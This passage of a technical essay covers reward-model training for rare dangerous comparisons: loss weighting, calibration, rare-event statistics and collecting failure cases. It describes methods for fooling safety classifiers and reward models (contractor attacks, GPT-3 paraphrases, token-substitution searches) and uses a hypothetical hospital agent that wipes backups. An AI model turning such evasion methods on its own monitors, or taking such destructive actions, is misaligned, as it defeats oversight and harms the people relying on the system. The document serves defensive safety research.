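usually with $\alpha=1$. Below a gap of 1 it is a rescaled version of the ordinary logistic loss. Multiplying $1/\Delta$ by 10 is no longer equivalent to subtracting a constant from the gap, so the weight still matters when gaps are large. In the example with two features, the ratio of the dangerous gap to the ordinary one now tends to the cube root of the weight. At a weight of 10 that is 2.15, and the model goes on ranking the new pair correctly however long it trains.

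The cube root makes the required weights very large. When one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues prove good results with a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rarer class. If ordinary comparisons are 499 times as common as dangerous ones, that weight is about 124 million. Even at an imbalance of 10:1, they limited some weights to keep training stable.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, instead multiply the model's output by a different constant for each class or group. Adapted to comparisons, a loss with a weight $w$, a margin $m$ and a scale $s$ would be

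$$L = -w\log\sigma(s\Delta - m).$$

Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear models, only the scale affects the direction to which training converges. The effect of a margin fades like that of a weight, as expected from the earlier result that a margin of $m$ acts on a well-ranked pair like a weight of $e^m$. With a scale of 0.5 on the dangerous comparison and 1 on the ordinary one, the ratio of the two gaps in the example tends to 2.

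They also found that scaling can be harmful at the start of training. When all scores are zero, a scale of 0.5 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5, so it halves the influence of the comparisons it is meant to emphasize. Adding a margin, or a weight of 2, can offset this.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues compared several of these methods on classifiers trained until they fit every training image. "Smallest group" gives the lowest accuracy among the four CelebA groups, and the last column is for cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance.

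| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, smallest group | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, equal weights | 79.6% | 43.1% | 60.5% |
| Ordinary loss, importance weights | 79.3% | 43.1% | 57.8% |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | 82.3% | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| Kini and colleagues' loss, tuned | 82.6% | 51.3% | 69.3% |
| Polynomial tail, tuned weights | 82.4% | 53.3% | 67.3% |

Importance weights did not help the worst group under the ordinary loss, but both new losses did. Discarding data helped that group far more, though the standard error was 8.6 points. Tuning also matters, since Kini and colleagues' loss scored only 58.6% on cats and dogs with settings from the range they suggested.

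Both losses can be written for pairs, but they change how a reward gap relates to the share of people who prefer one response. Suppose 99% of people prefer the safe behaviour. The Bradley-Terry loss fits a gap of 4.6, and the polynomial loss fits 5.6. At 99.9% the gaps are 6.9 and 17.7, so the polynomial loss would greatly exaggerate small differences between near-unanimous preferences.

A scale of 0.5 doubles the gap that matches any preference rate. At 99% agreement, the gap is 9.2, which is what the hospital agent needs when β is 1. At 60% agreement, it is only 0.8, compared with 2.3 for a margin of 3, so scaling exaggerates the gap less when labels are disputed. The scaled loss therefore looks more suitable than the margin loss for dangerous comparisons, but the experiments behind it used classifiers.

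### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a network can learn the right features and still make little use of them. The paper studied Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of birds appear on a matching background, such as a waterbird over water. An ordinary classifier scored 73.8% on its worst group because it relied partly on the background. On plain grey backgrounds at test time, the same classifier scored 93.7%.

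Their remedy retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This matched or beat much more complicated methods. It worked significantly better with held-out examples than with examples from the original training set.

Balancing only the classes, without group labels, can also help. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports worst-group accuracy gains of up to 17% on three datasets, and suggests the method for large language models because it avoids training a new model.

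The same approach is easy to apply to a reward model because its last layer is already linear. Retraining that layer amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two behaviours' internal representations. Retraining only the last layer also makes it practical to discard data. A dataset cut down to 200 dangerous and 200 ordinary comparisons would be much too small to train a whole network well, but it may be enough for one layer.

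With 4,096 inputs and 400 comparisons, though, the last layer alone can probably fit every pair, so the developer still needs to penalize large parameters in that layer. How the developer balances the data also matters. In tests on two image datasets, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice between discarding, resampling and reweighting greatly affected worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy.

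Retraining the last layer can't add features that the network never learned. If two plans have nearly identical representations, the new layer has little information for telling them apart. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on realistic medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but is still susceptible to misleading correlations.

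### Whether reward models train for long enough

Most reward models probably never train long enough for weights to lose their effect. Developers usually go through the data once, so each comparison is new to the model when it affects the parameters. People also disagree about ordinary preferences, and a model can't fit those disagreements perfectly without memorising individual pairs. The experiments in which weights lost their effect took hundreds of epochs, or more than 100 for BERT. Bai and colleagues' larger models were less sensitive to weights, which may be a mild form of the same effect, but their sweep can't confirm that.

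Oversampling changes this because the model again makes repeated passes over the dangerous comparisons. At 100 times the normal rate, it can memorise all 200 of them long before it fits the rest. A large loss weight can have a similar effect in fewer steps.

Once the model has memorised a pair, the weight on it has very little effect. At a gap of 8, the gradient factor is 0.0003. A weight of 100 raises it to only 0.03, about an eighth of the factor for an ordinary comparison with a gap of 1 and a weight of 1.

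*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) compared ways of balancing classes on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Both resampling and reweighting caused worst-group accuracy to collapse over long training runs. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting on the rarest group within the rarer class, whose few examples were repeated far more often or weighted far more heavily than the others. A reward model could similarly memorise a few severe cases and become worse at recognising new ones.

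### Signs of memorisation

The clearest sign is a training loss near zero on the dangerous comparisons but poor accuracy on held-out ones. Suppose the model has a score gap of 8 on every dangerous training pair, for a loss of 0.0003. On new dangerous pairs it is equally confident but ranks only 70% correctly. Its held-out loss is then about 2.4, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both responses the same score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a mediocre model and might raise the weight, which would make the problem worse.

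It helps to plot the gap on dangerous training pairs and the held-out loss throughout training, because the two curves often separate gradually. If the gap keeps growing after the held-out loss has started to rise, further repetition is probably making the model more confident without teaching it anything new. Held-out accuracy may still be improving at that point, so the developer should record it along with the loss.

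A separate test run can check for memorisation. The developer swaps the labels on ten clear-cut ordinary comparisons and repeats them as often as the dangerous ones. A model that has learned general preferences should be slow to fit the swapped labels. If it soon ranks all ten as labelled but still ranks similar held-out pairs correctly, that amount of repetition is enough for the model to memorise individual pairs.

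Work on safety training also suggests that large training gaps can be misleading. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train policies, not reward models. They took 20,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and estimated how strongly the language model associated each response with its prompt. They then split the comparisons into those whose two responses had similar estimates and those whose estimates differed more.

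Training on the second half produced larger reward gaps but less safe policies. For the language model Mistral 7B, the policy trained on the first half scored 1.28 points higher on StrongReject, a test of responses to harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Zhao and colleagues plausibly interpret this as overfitting, but the two halves contained different comparisons, and the second may have been less useful for learning about safety.

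The proposed remedy, B-DPO, reduces the influence of whichever response in a pair the model already associates more strongly with the prompt, and increases the influence of the other. It also rescales the loss to keep the overall strength of each update the same. After one epoch, Qwen2 7B scored 92.0% on StrongReject with B-DPO, compared with 84.0% with standard direct preference optimisation. Mistral 7B scored 73.5% with B-DPO and 70.3% with the standard method.

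The method doesn't carry over directly to a reward model. The method multiplies the two responses' scores by different numbers before subtracting them, so adding the same constant to both scores would change the loss. That constant is arbitrary in a Bradley-Terry reward model, whereas in direct preference optimisation the reference policy fixes it.

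## Keeping scores calibrated after reweighting

A reward model that has memorised its dangerous comparisons may give new ones a score gap of 8 and still rank only 70% of them correctly. A gap of 8 implies that 99.97% of people prefer the higher-scoring behaviour, so the model is badly calibrated. A model is calibrated if people choose the favoured behaviour in 90% of the pairs to which it gives a probability of 90%, and likewise for every other probability.

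Calibration matters when a developer adds scores from different reward models, though not when ranking responses by a single model's scores, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. Suppose a dangerous plan beats a safe one by 2 points on a helpfulness reward model and loses by 3 points on a harmlessness reward model. The safe plan has the higher total, but if overconfidence doubled the helpfulness scores, the dangerous plan would. Calibration also matters in policy training, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty coefficient β.

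Thresholds on a single score are also problematic because a Bradley-Terry model learns only the differences between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step for uses such as blocking unsafe responses. *InfAlign* (2024) gives some evidence that the same score can mean different things on different prompts. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then compared each score with the response's rank among the 100. The relationship varied by prompt, so a fixed threshold could exclude half the responses to one prompt and hardly any to another.

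### Measuring calibration on pairs

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, adapt it to rankings, including rankings of two items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|I_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(I_b) - \text{conf}(I_b)\big|.$$

Here $I_b$ is the set of cases whose predicted probability falls in bin $b$, such as 80% to 90%. The formula compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted ranking occurs, then averages the differences over all $n$ cases.

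Before checking calibration, a developer should shuffle the order within each pair. If the dataset always lists the preferred behaviour first, the first behaviour wins 100% of the time in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always puts the preferred item second, so its calibration diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities.

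Dangerous comparisons are so rare that they barely affect the overall calibration error. Suppose 200 of 100,000 comparisons are dangerous, and people prefer the safe behaviour in 99% of them. If the model predicts only 50% for each, that adds at most 0.001 to the error. Mistakes can also cancel out within a bin of similar predictions. If a model predicts 90% for 1,000 pairs, and the true rate is 95% on 800 ordinary pairs and 70% on 200 dangerous ones, the average true rate is 90% and the bin shows no error. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about AI labellers, whose judgements can be calibrated on average and still bias the fitted reward.

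Developers can calculate calibration error on the dangerous pairs alone. If there are only a few dozen, splitting them into ten bins would leave a handful in each, so it is better to compare the average prediction with the observed rate across all of them. Developers must also decide whose preferences count, because individual votes may favour the safe behaviour 90% of the time while the majority of five specialists favours it almost always, and no model can match both rates.

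Work on reward model calibration is recent. Thies and colleagues describe two approaches from 2025: training several reward models whose combined predictions match the spread of people's opinions, and training a single model to capture the size of differences better. Their own study tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model scores four responses, one of which is correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The result is mildly encouraging for safety, but the test measures calibration against correct answers, not against how often people disagree, and it doesn't separate catastrophic cases from milder ones.

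### What statisticians know about rare events

The standard reference on rare events in logistic regression is a political science paper, King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). They used data on pairs of countries, in which 1,042 of 303,814 observations (0.34%) were wars, and showed that logistic regression underestimates the probability of such events. A small sample of wars usually misses the most unusual ones, so the estimated boundary between peace and war is too far towards war.

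In a simplified case, the only unknown is the intercept, the constant that sets the overall event rate. The bias in its estimate is then about

$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi\,(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of an event. For rare events this is roughly minus one half divided by the number of events. With 200 events in 100,000 observations the bias is only −0.0025, but with five events it is −0.1.

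King and Zeng also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of many combinations of sample size and event rate. With 20,000 observations and events in 0.15% of them, their corrected estimates of relative risk differed from the ordinary ones by 53.5 percentage points on average. The true risk in that simulation rises about 7.4-fold between the two cases they compared, so the difference is only about 7% of the ratio.

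Their other correction is for a changed event rate. Researchers can save money by collecting every war and only a small random sample of peaceful pairs, but the model will then greatly overestimate the risk of war. The remedy is to subtract

$$\log\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

from the intercept, where $\tau$ is the true share of events and $\bar y$ is their share in the sample. With equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, the correction is 5.67. The other coefficients need no adjustment if the model has the right form.

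Such sampling loses little information because the events hold most of it. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that the precision of the estimates depends on the number of events, not the number of observations. In one simulation, the dataset grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations while the average number of events grew from 20 to 160. The squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold increase in events.

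Wang also found that repeating each event a random number of times can reduce precision, raising the variance by up to 25% in the scheme analysed. The randomness causes this loss, so repeating every event equally often and then dividing by the number of repeats would avoid it.

### Damage from balancing medical data

Balancing a dataset without a correction can distort probabilities badly. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and events in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. They fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to data with equal numbers of patients with and without the event. They balanced the data by discarding patients without the event, duplicating patients with it, or using SMOTE, which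 creates synthetic patients by interpolating between real ones.

Balancing made the predicted risks far too high and didn't make the models better at ranking patients by risk. With events in 1% of patients, the typical correction needed to the predicted log-odds was between −0.05 and 0.03 without balancing, and −4.5 or lower with it. This is close to the correction given by King and Zeng's formula, which is −log 99, or about −4.6. An error of that size makes a true risk of 1% appear to be 50%. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data removed the average error in nearly every scenario.

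Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also tested the methods on 3,369 women with tumours in or near an ovary, of which 20% were malignant. With a risk threshold of 50%, the ordinary models detected about 30% of the cancers in the test set. Balancing the data raised this to around 70%. Lowering the threshold to 19.2% without balancing also raised it to around 70%, with a similar increase in false alarms.

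Later studies mostly support this. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested the same three methods on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using several kinds of model. Balancing slightly worsened ranking and clearly worsened the predicted probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a study of 1,566 prediction models in which balancing also led to overestimated risks and generally did not improve ranking. It also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage.

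Loss weights can have the same effect as balancing. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a model that gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. The review notes the effect in the model's calibration curves. These weights should shift the log-odds by log 124, or about 4.8.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that class weights raised the calibration error of tree-based models only from 0.052 to 0.058, whereas discarding common examples raised it to 0.186. The increase from weighting may have been small partly because Liu let the trees in one type of model grow until they fitted their training data, and weights have little effect on models that can fit all of it.

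### Why reward models need a different correction

In all these studies, the rare thing is a label, such as war or cancer, whereas dangerous comparisons are a rare kind of input. Each dangerous comparison has a winner and a loser like any other, and the order in which the dataset stores the two behaviours is arbitrary. If the order is random within each pair, the first behaviour wins half the time before and after reweighting, so $\tau$ and $\bar y$ are both 0.5 and King and Zeng's correction is log 1, or zero.

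A Bradley-Terry model has no intercept to correct. Adding one would change the formula to $\sigma(\Delta + b)$, so two equally good behaviours would no longer each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Whichever behaviour the dataset listed first would have an advantage.

The finding that balancing doesn't improve ranking may not carry over to reward models either. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used small models of the right form, whereas a reward model may lack the capacity or training time to fit every comparison. Weights can help in that situation, as Bai and colleagues' sweep shows: moderate weights improved mean accuracy.

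Among the dangerous comparisons, the rare labels are votes for the dangerous behaviour. Suppose 200 dangerous comparisons share the same true reward gap, and only two labels favour the dangerous side. The estimated gap is 4.6, with a standard error of 0.71, so the true rate of preference for the safe side could easily be anywhere from 96% to 99.8%. King and Zeng's approximation suggests that the estimate is also about 0.25 too high, which makes votes for the dangerous side look rarer than they are. Another 100,000 ordinary comparisons would barely improve the estimate's precision.

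### Subtracting the effect of the weights

The right correction depends on whether the weight changes with the winner. If a comparison has weight $w_A$ when A wins and $w_B$ when B wins, the fitted gap exceeds the true one by $\log(w_A/w_B)$, as shown earlier. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, point out that this holds even if the ratio varies from one input to another. The developer can therefore recover the true gap for each pair:

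$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = \Delta_{\text{fitted}} - \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

If the weight depends only on the pair, $w_A$ equals $w_B$, so there is nothing to subtract. King and Zeng similarly say that sampling needs no correction if researchers select cases only by their explanatory variables.

Suppose the hospital agent can list files, delete one month of backups or delete all of them. The developer gives a comparison a weight of 10 when the less harmful behaviour wins and 1 when it loses.

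| Pair, less harmful behaviour first | True preference rate | True gap | Gap implied by weighted data | After subtracting log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files, delete one month | 90% | 2.20 | 4.50 | 2.20 |
| Delete one month, delete all | 80% | 1.39 | 3.69 | 1.39 |
| List files, delete all | 97.3% | 3.58 | 5.89 | 3.58 |

The true gaps of 2.20 and 1.39 add up to the third, 3.58, apart from rounding, but the weighted gaps of 4.50 and 3.69 add up to 8.19 instead of 5.89. No set of three scores can produce all three weighted gaps, so the fitted scores will be a compromise, and subtracting log 10 afterwards won't recover the true gaps. Using a weight of 100 for comparisons where listing files beats deleting everything would make the weighted gaps add up.

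It is safer to put the correction inside the loss:

$$L = -w\log\sigma\!\left(\Delta + \log\frac{w}{w'}\right),$$

where $w$ is the comparison's weight and $w'$ is the weight it would have had if the other behaviour had won. The scores then tend towards the true gaps without any later subtraction, even under the inconsistent rule. When the less harmful behaviour wins, this amounts to a negative margin of 2.3.

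Fithian and Hastie use a similar correction to train on less data. Applied to reward models, their method would first fit a rough pilot model, then keep each comparison with probability equal to one minus the probability the pilot gives to the observed label. This drops most of the comparisons that the pilot confidently ranks correctly and keeps most of those it gets badly wrong. Adding the pilot's reward gap to the newly fitted one corrects the distortion from this sampling. For a correctly specified logistic regression with a good, independent pilot, the variance is exactly twice that of training on all the data.

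These corrections can fail when the model has the wrong form. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an imaginary disease. Oatmeal protects most people but raises the risk for those with a family history, but the model can only give oatmeal a single effect. Fitted to the whole population, the model estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. Fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds by 0.44, and adjusting the intercept doesn't change that estimate. A reward model that can't distinguish a risky shortcut from a harmless one could make a similar mistake.

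Weights on pairs do change the probabilities when training penalises large scores. Suppose people prefer the safe behaviour 99% of the time, which corresponds to a true score gap of 4.6, and training adds the penalty of $0.005\Delta^2$ from the earlier example. The model's prediction then becomes better calibrated as the weight grows, from 95.9% at a weight of 1 to 98.6% at 10 and 99.0% at 100.

### Recalibrating on held-out pairs

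If a model is over- or underconfident for unknown reasons, the developer can divide its score gaps by a temperature $T$, making the predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta/T)$. The best temperature minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out comparisons. A value above 1 corrects overconfidence.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested temperature scaling on general-purpose language models used as content moderators. Using a single temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling did not change the ranking of cases or the rates of false alarms and misses. Likewise, no positive temperature can correct a reward model that ranks a dangerous comparison backwards.

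A single temperature fitted to all comparisons mostly reflects the ordinary ones, so dangerous pairs may need a separate one. But a few dozen pairs are too few to estimate it well. Suppose a developer has 40 held-out dangerous pairs, the model gives each a gap of 3, and the true rate at which people agree with the model is 95%. The correct temperature is then 1.02.

| Labels that contradict the model | Chance of this result | Estimated gap | Fitted temperature |
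|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | Infinite | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 3.66 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 28% | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 19% | 2.51 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 9% | 2.20 | 1.37 |

With β at 0.1, going from one contradictory label to four changes the policy's odds of choosing the dangerous behaviour by a factor of more than two million. When no label contradicts the model, the fit has no finite solution. King and Zeng mention a method by David Firth that still gives a finite estimate. Here it amounts to adding half a label to each side, which gives a gap of 4.4 and a temperature of 0.68. That estimate is usable, but it reflects the method's assumptions as much as the data. It is more cautious to start from the temperature for all pairs and move the dangerous group's temperature away from it only when the evidence is strong.

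Using separate temperatures for safe-dangerous pairs and ordinary pairs also doesn't give each behaviour a single score. Suppose listing files scores 1, deleting temporary files 0.8 and wiping the backups −2, and a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps for dangerous pairs only. The two safe behaviours then score 6 and 5.6 above the wipe, which implies a gap of 0.4 between them, but comparing them directly still gives 0.2. A policy needs one score per behaviour, so it is better to assign temperatures to whole situations, such as every task with access to backups. Within a situation, changing the temperature is equivalent to changing β.

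The developer could instead subtract one constant from every dangerous behaviour's score. If the developer always lists the safe behaviour first in safe-dangerous pairs, the order is no longer arbitrary, and this constant acts like the missing intercept. The shortage of contradictory labels makes the constant hard to estimate too.

### Overstating danger on purpose

Some developers may want a reward model to exaggerate danger, because preference rates don't measure severity and the policy responds to the reward gap whether or not it is calibrated. If people prefer listing files to wiping the backups 90% of the time, the calibrated gap is 2.2. With β at 1, the gap must be 9.2 to keep the hospital agent from wiping them too often, so a calibrated model would fall far short.

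Developers risk counting the same harm twice. If one developer gives safe wins ten times the weight of dangerous ones, and a colleague later subtracts 2.3 from the scores of dangerous actions for the same reason, the odds of a dangerous action fall by a factor of 100 instead of 10 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, they fall by a factor of $10^{20}$ instead of $10^{10}$. The odds of any useful action that the model wrongly treats as dangerous fall by the same factor.

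In the ovarian tumour data, balancing made a woman with a 20% risk appear to have a risk of about 51%. A doctor who treats patients above a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the threshold already accounts for the harm of missing a cancer. At thresholds of 30% or more, using the balanced models could be worse than treating nobody.

Like Elkan, van den Goorbergh and colleagues favour accurate probabilities and a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error is. For a calibrated reward model, that means adding a separate penalty on dangerous behaviours, which the developer can change without retraining the model. In the hospital example, the penalty would be 7.0 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, no penalty is needed because the calibrated gap of 2.2 is already large enough.

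A separate penalty is the better choice when danger is easy to recognise. Otherwise, giving more weight to comparisons that the safe response won is a reasonable substitute, provided the developer records the weighting ratio and doesn't penalise the same danger again during policy training.

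## Collecting more dangerous comparisons

Two hundred dangerous comparisons at a weight of 100 have as much influence as 20,000 ordinary ones, but they still contain only the information of 200. Weighting therefore doesn't reduce the standard error of 0.71 in the earlier estimate of their reward gap. Halving that error would take 800 dangerous comparisons.

Weighting also can't help a model learn about dangers that are missing from the dataset. Suppose one kind of danger, such as locking doctors out of patient records, makes up 1% of all dangerous comparisons. A random sample of 200 dangerous comparisons has a 13% chance of missing it. For a kind that makes up 0.2%, the chance is 67%, and it falls to 14% with a sample of 1,000.

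Labeling each of the 200 dangerous comparisons five times takes 800 extra labels, which could instead cover 800 new dangerous comparisons. At an error rate of 5%, about 40 of the new labels would be wrong, but the model would train on five times as many dangerous situations. Only 0.2% of comparisons are dangerous, so finding 800 more would mean collecting about 400,000 in the ordinary way. It therefore makes sense to produce them on purpose.

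### Provoking and simulating danger

The simplest way to collect more dangerous comparisons is to ask people to provoke harmful behaviour, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. Another is to simulate dangerous situations. A developer could give the hospital agent a copy of the server with dummy data, run both plans to the end, and check whether the backups survived. The simulation would also catch dangers that labellers miss.

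In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured what a deliberate search for failures can achieve. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier judged one continuation at a time, so this was not preference learning. But a single missed injury counted as a catastrophe, and only 2.4% of random continuations contained an injury.

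The team trained the classifier on labelled stories, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote stories that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors edited injurious stories with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

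New examples replaced an equal number of the original ones, so every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 examples. Other contractors labelled the results.

| Source | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The classifier became harder to fool. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. At 13 minutes each, finding 800 failures would take about 170 hours, whereas reading 400,000 ordinary comparisons at a minute each would take about 6,700 hours. Long agent plans would take longer to write than four-sentence stories, but the gap between 170 and 6,700 hours is large.

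Performance on ordinary stories did not improve. The test set had 100,033 random examples, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two of the injurious examples, and the three later versions missed three, two and two. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the miss rate. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very strict threshold. They blocked any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones.

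Some severe failures also remained, as the researchers could still use the same tool to write stories with direct injuries that their classifiers accepted. Part of the measured gain may come from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style, since the final attacks resembled those in the training data.

The team also tried showing the handwritten examples to the classifier three to five times as often, but this seemed to have almost no effect. They didn't measure this rigorously, and injurious examples already appeared several times each. Still, the result suggests that the classifier learned more from new failures than from repeats of old ones.

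### Searching for responses with the wrong score

More recent work automates the search and applies it to reward models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, looked for bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores. To find the bad ones, they started with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each step they chose one of its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) that raised the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find the good ones, they used a model trained on the correct preferences and chose tokens that lowered the reward.

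They applied this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. They added the new responses that reversed the reward model's ranking to the data with the correct labels, then retrained the model from scratch. The new 7-billion-parameter model was more robust to harmful text disguised by padding, repetition or misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be noise.

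For rare dangers, the failures that matter most are bad responses with high scores. The search found these only about as well as simpler methods, such as random edits. It was clearly better at finding good responses with low scores.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a repeated attack that searches for responses that a reward model scores above an ordinary response, even though a measure based on two reward models shows high uncertainty. Each round adds about 1,000 pairs in which the ordinary response is labeled as better, then trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded, though a different attack might have succeeded.

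Both methods infer the label from how they produced the response, which is risky because a search for disagreements also finds labelling mistakes. Suppose a search produces 10,000 pairs, the reward model misranks 2% of them, and 3% of the labels are wrong. If the developer keeps only the pairs where the model's ranking differs from the label, 194 are real failures and 294 are correct rankings with wrong labels, so about 60% of the new data would teach the model the wrong preference.

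Ziegler and colleagues' data show a similar problem. Contractors were supposed to submit only stories they considered injurious, but labellers agreed with them on fewer than half of the handwritten ones. Two labellers disagreed on about 10% of adversarial test examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Specialists should therefore check every pair that a search finds before the developer gives it extra weight.

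### Choosing which responses to compare

Developers often build comparisons by having a model write $N$ responses to a prompt. A judge picks the best, and the developers pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studied what reward models learn from such pairs.

Sampling several responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst can make dangerous comparisons more common. Suppose 0.1% of responses are dangerous, so about 0.2% of ordinary pairs contain one. With 16 responses per prompt, this raises the share to about 1.6%, provided the judge recognises the danger. Pairing the best with a random other response instead lowers the share from 0.2% to about 0.1%.

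However, a large $N$ narrows the range that the comparisons cover, because the best response in each group is nearly always excellent. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, pairs chosen from two responses gave accuracy up to 10 points higher than pairs chosen from eight. When comparisons were scarce, the larger groups did better. On real chat data, 2,048 comparisons with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N=2$, but required twice as many generated responses. A large $N$ therefore suits a developer limited mainly by the number of labels.

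The pool of responses matters as well as $N$. Pukdee and colleagues derived the reward that a Bradley-Terry model learns when the rejected response is an independent draw from the pool. Apart from a constant for each prompt, it is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{P(y \text{ is the best of } N)}{P(y \text{ is a random draw from the pool})}.$$

Suppose the pool for a prompt contains only three distinct responses, one dangerous, one mediocre and one good. With $N=4$, the formula gives these reward gaps:

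| Pool: dangerous, mediocre, good | Mediocre over dangerous | Good over mediocre | Good over dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10%, 70% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 4.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

Making the mediocre response more common nearly doubles its gap over the dangerous one. The gap between the good and mediocre responses shrinks, but that matters less for safety. In both pools, the gaps depend only on how the developer sampled the responses, so they don't measure how much harm the dangerous response would do.

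Pukdee and colleagues tested this on Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They used four responses per prompt and 512 comparisons, and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed 8-billion-parameter language model. To change the pool, they made responses in one range of reward scores much more or less common, then averaged test accuracy over ten random seeds. Accuracy improved most clearly when they added responses from the lowest-scoring 30%. It fell substantially when they added responses from the highest-scoring 30%, and it also fell when they removed low-scoring ones.

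They interpret this as evidence for keeping mediocre responses in the pool. But the lowest 30% also includes the worst responses, so the gain may have come from the additional harmful examples. Either way, a pool of polished answers is a poor source of safety comparisons. For the hospital agent, the pool should include careful plans, destructive plans, and clumsy but harmless ones, such as compressing old logs without asking.

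### Balanced categories and surface cues

A developer can also set a quota for each kind of danger. *HAIR* (Cheng, Ma and Wang, 2025) uses more than 10,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories, including insults, crime and physical harm. The language model GPT-3.5 answered each request with a refusal and a short explanation. The team then trained a separate reward model for each category to score these refusals above the policy's own replies.

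In a test on 1,000 prompts per category, the reward models scored the written refusal higher 89.6% to 92.4% of the time, compared with 78.9% to 85.6% for two public reward models. The team didn't train on an unbalanced version of the data, so the result doesn't show that the quotas helped. Equal quotas also give insults as many examples as physical harm, whereas a developer worried about catastrophes would want far more examples of severe harm.

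The test is also weak because GPT-3.5 wrote every correct answer in the same format. A reward model could score well by recognising GPT-3.5's style rather than the danger. Cheng and colleagues warn that their synthetic data may miss rare attack patterns.

Reward models easily learn surface cues from artificial comparisons. If only the dangerous plans in the data mention backups, a model may learn to penalise any plan that mentions them, including one that restores them. Testers can prevent this by writing a harmless twin for each dangerous plan. For a plan that wipes the only backup, the twin could use nearly the same words but delete a duplicate after checking the original. The dataset would then include comparisons in which the twin is preferred to a needless refusal.

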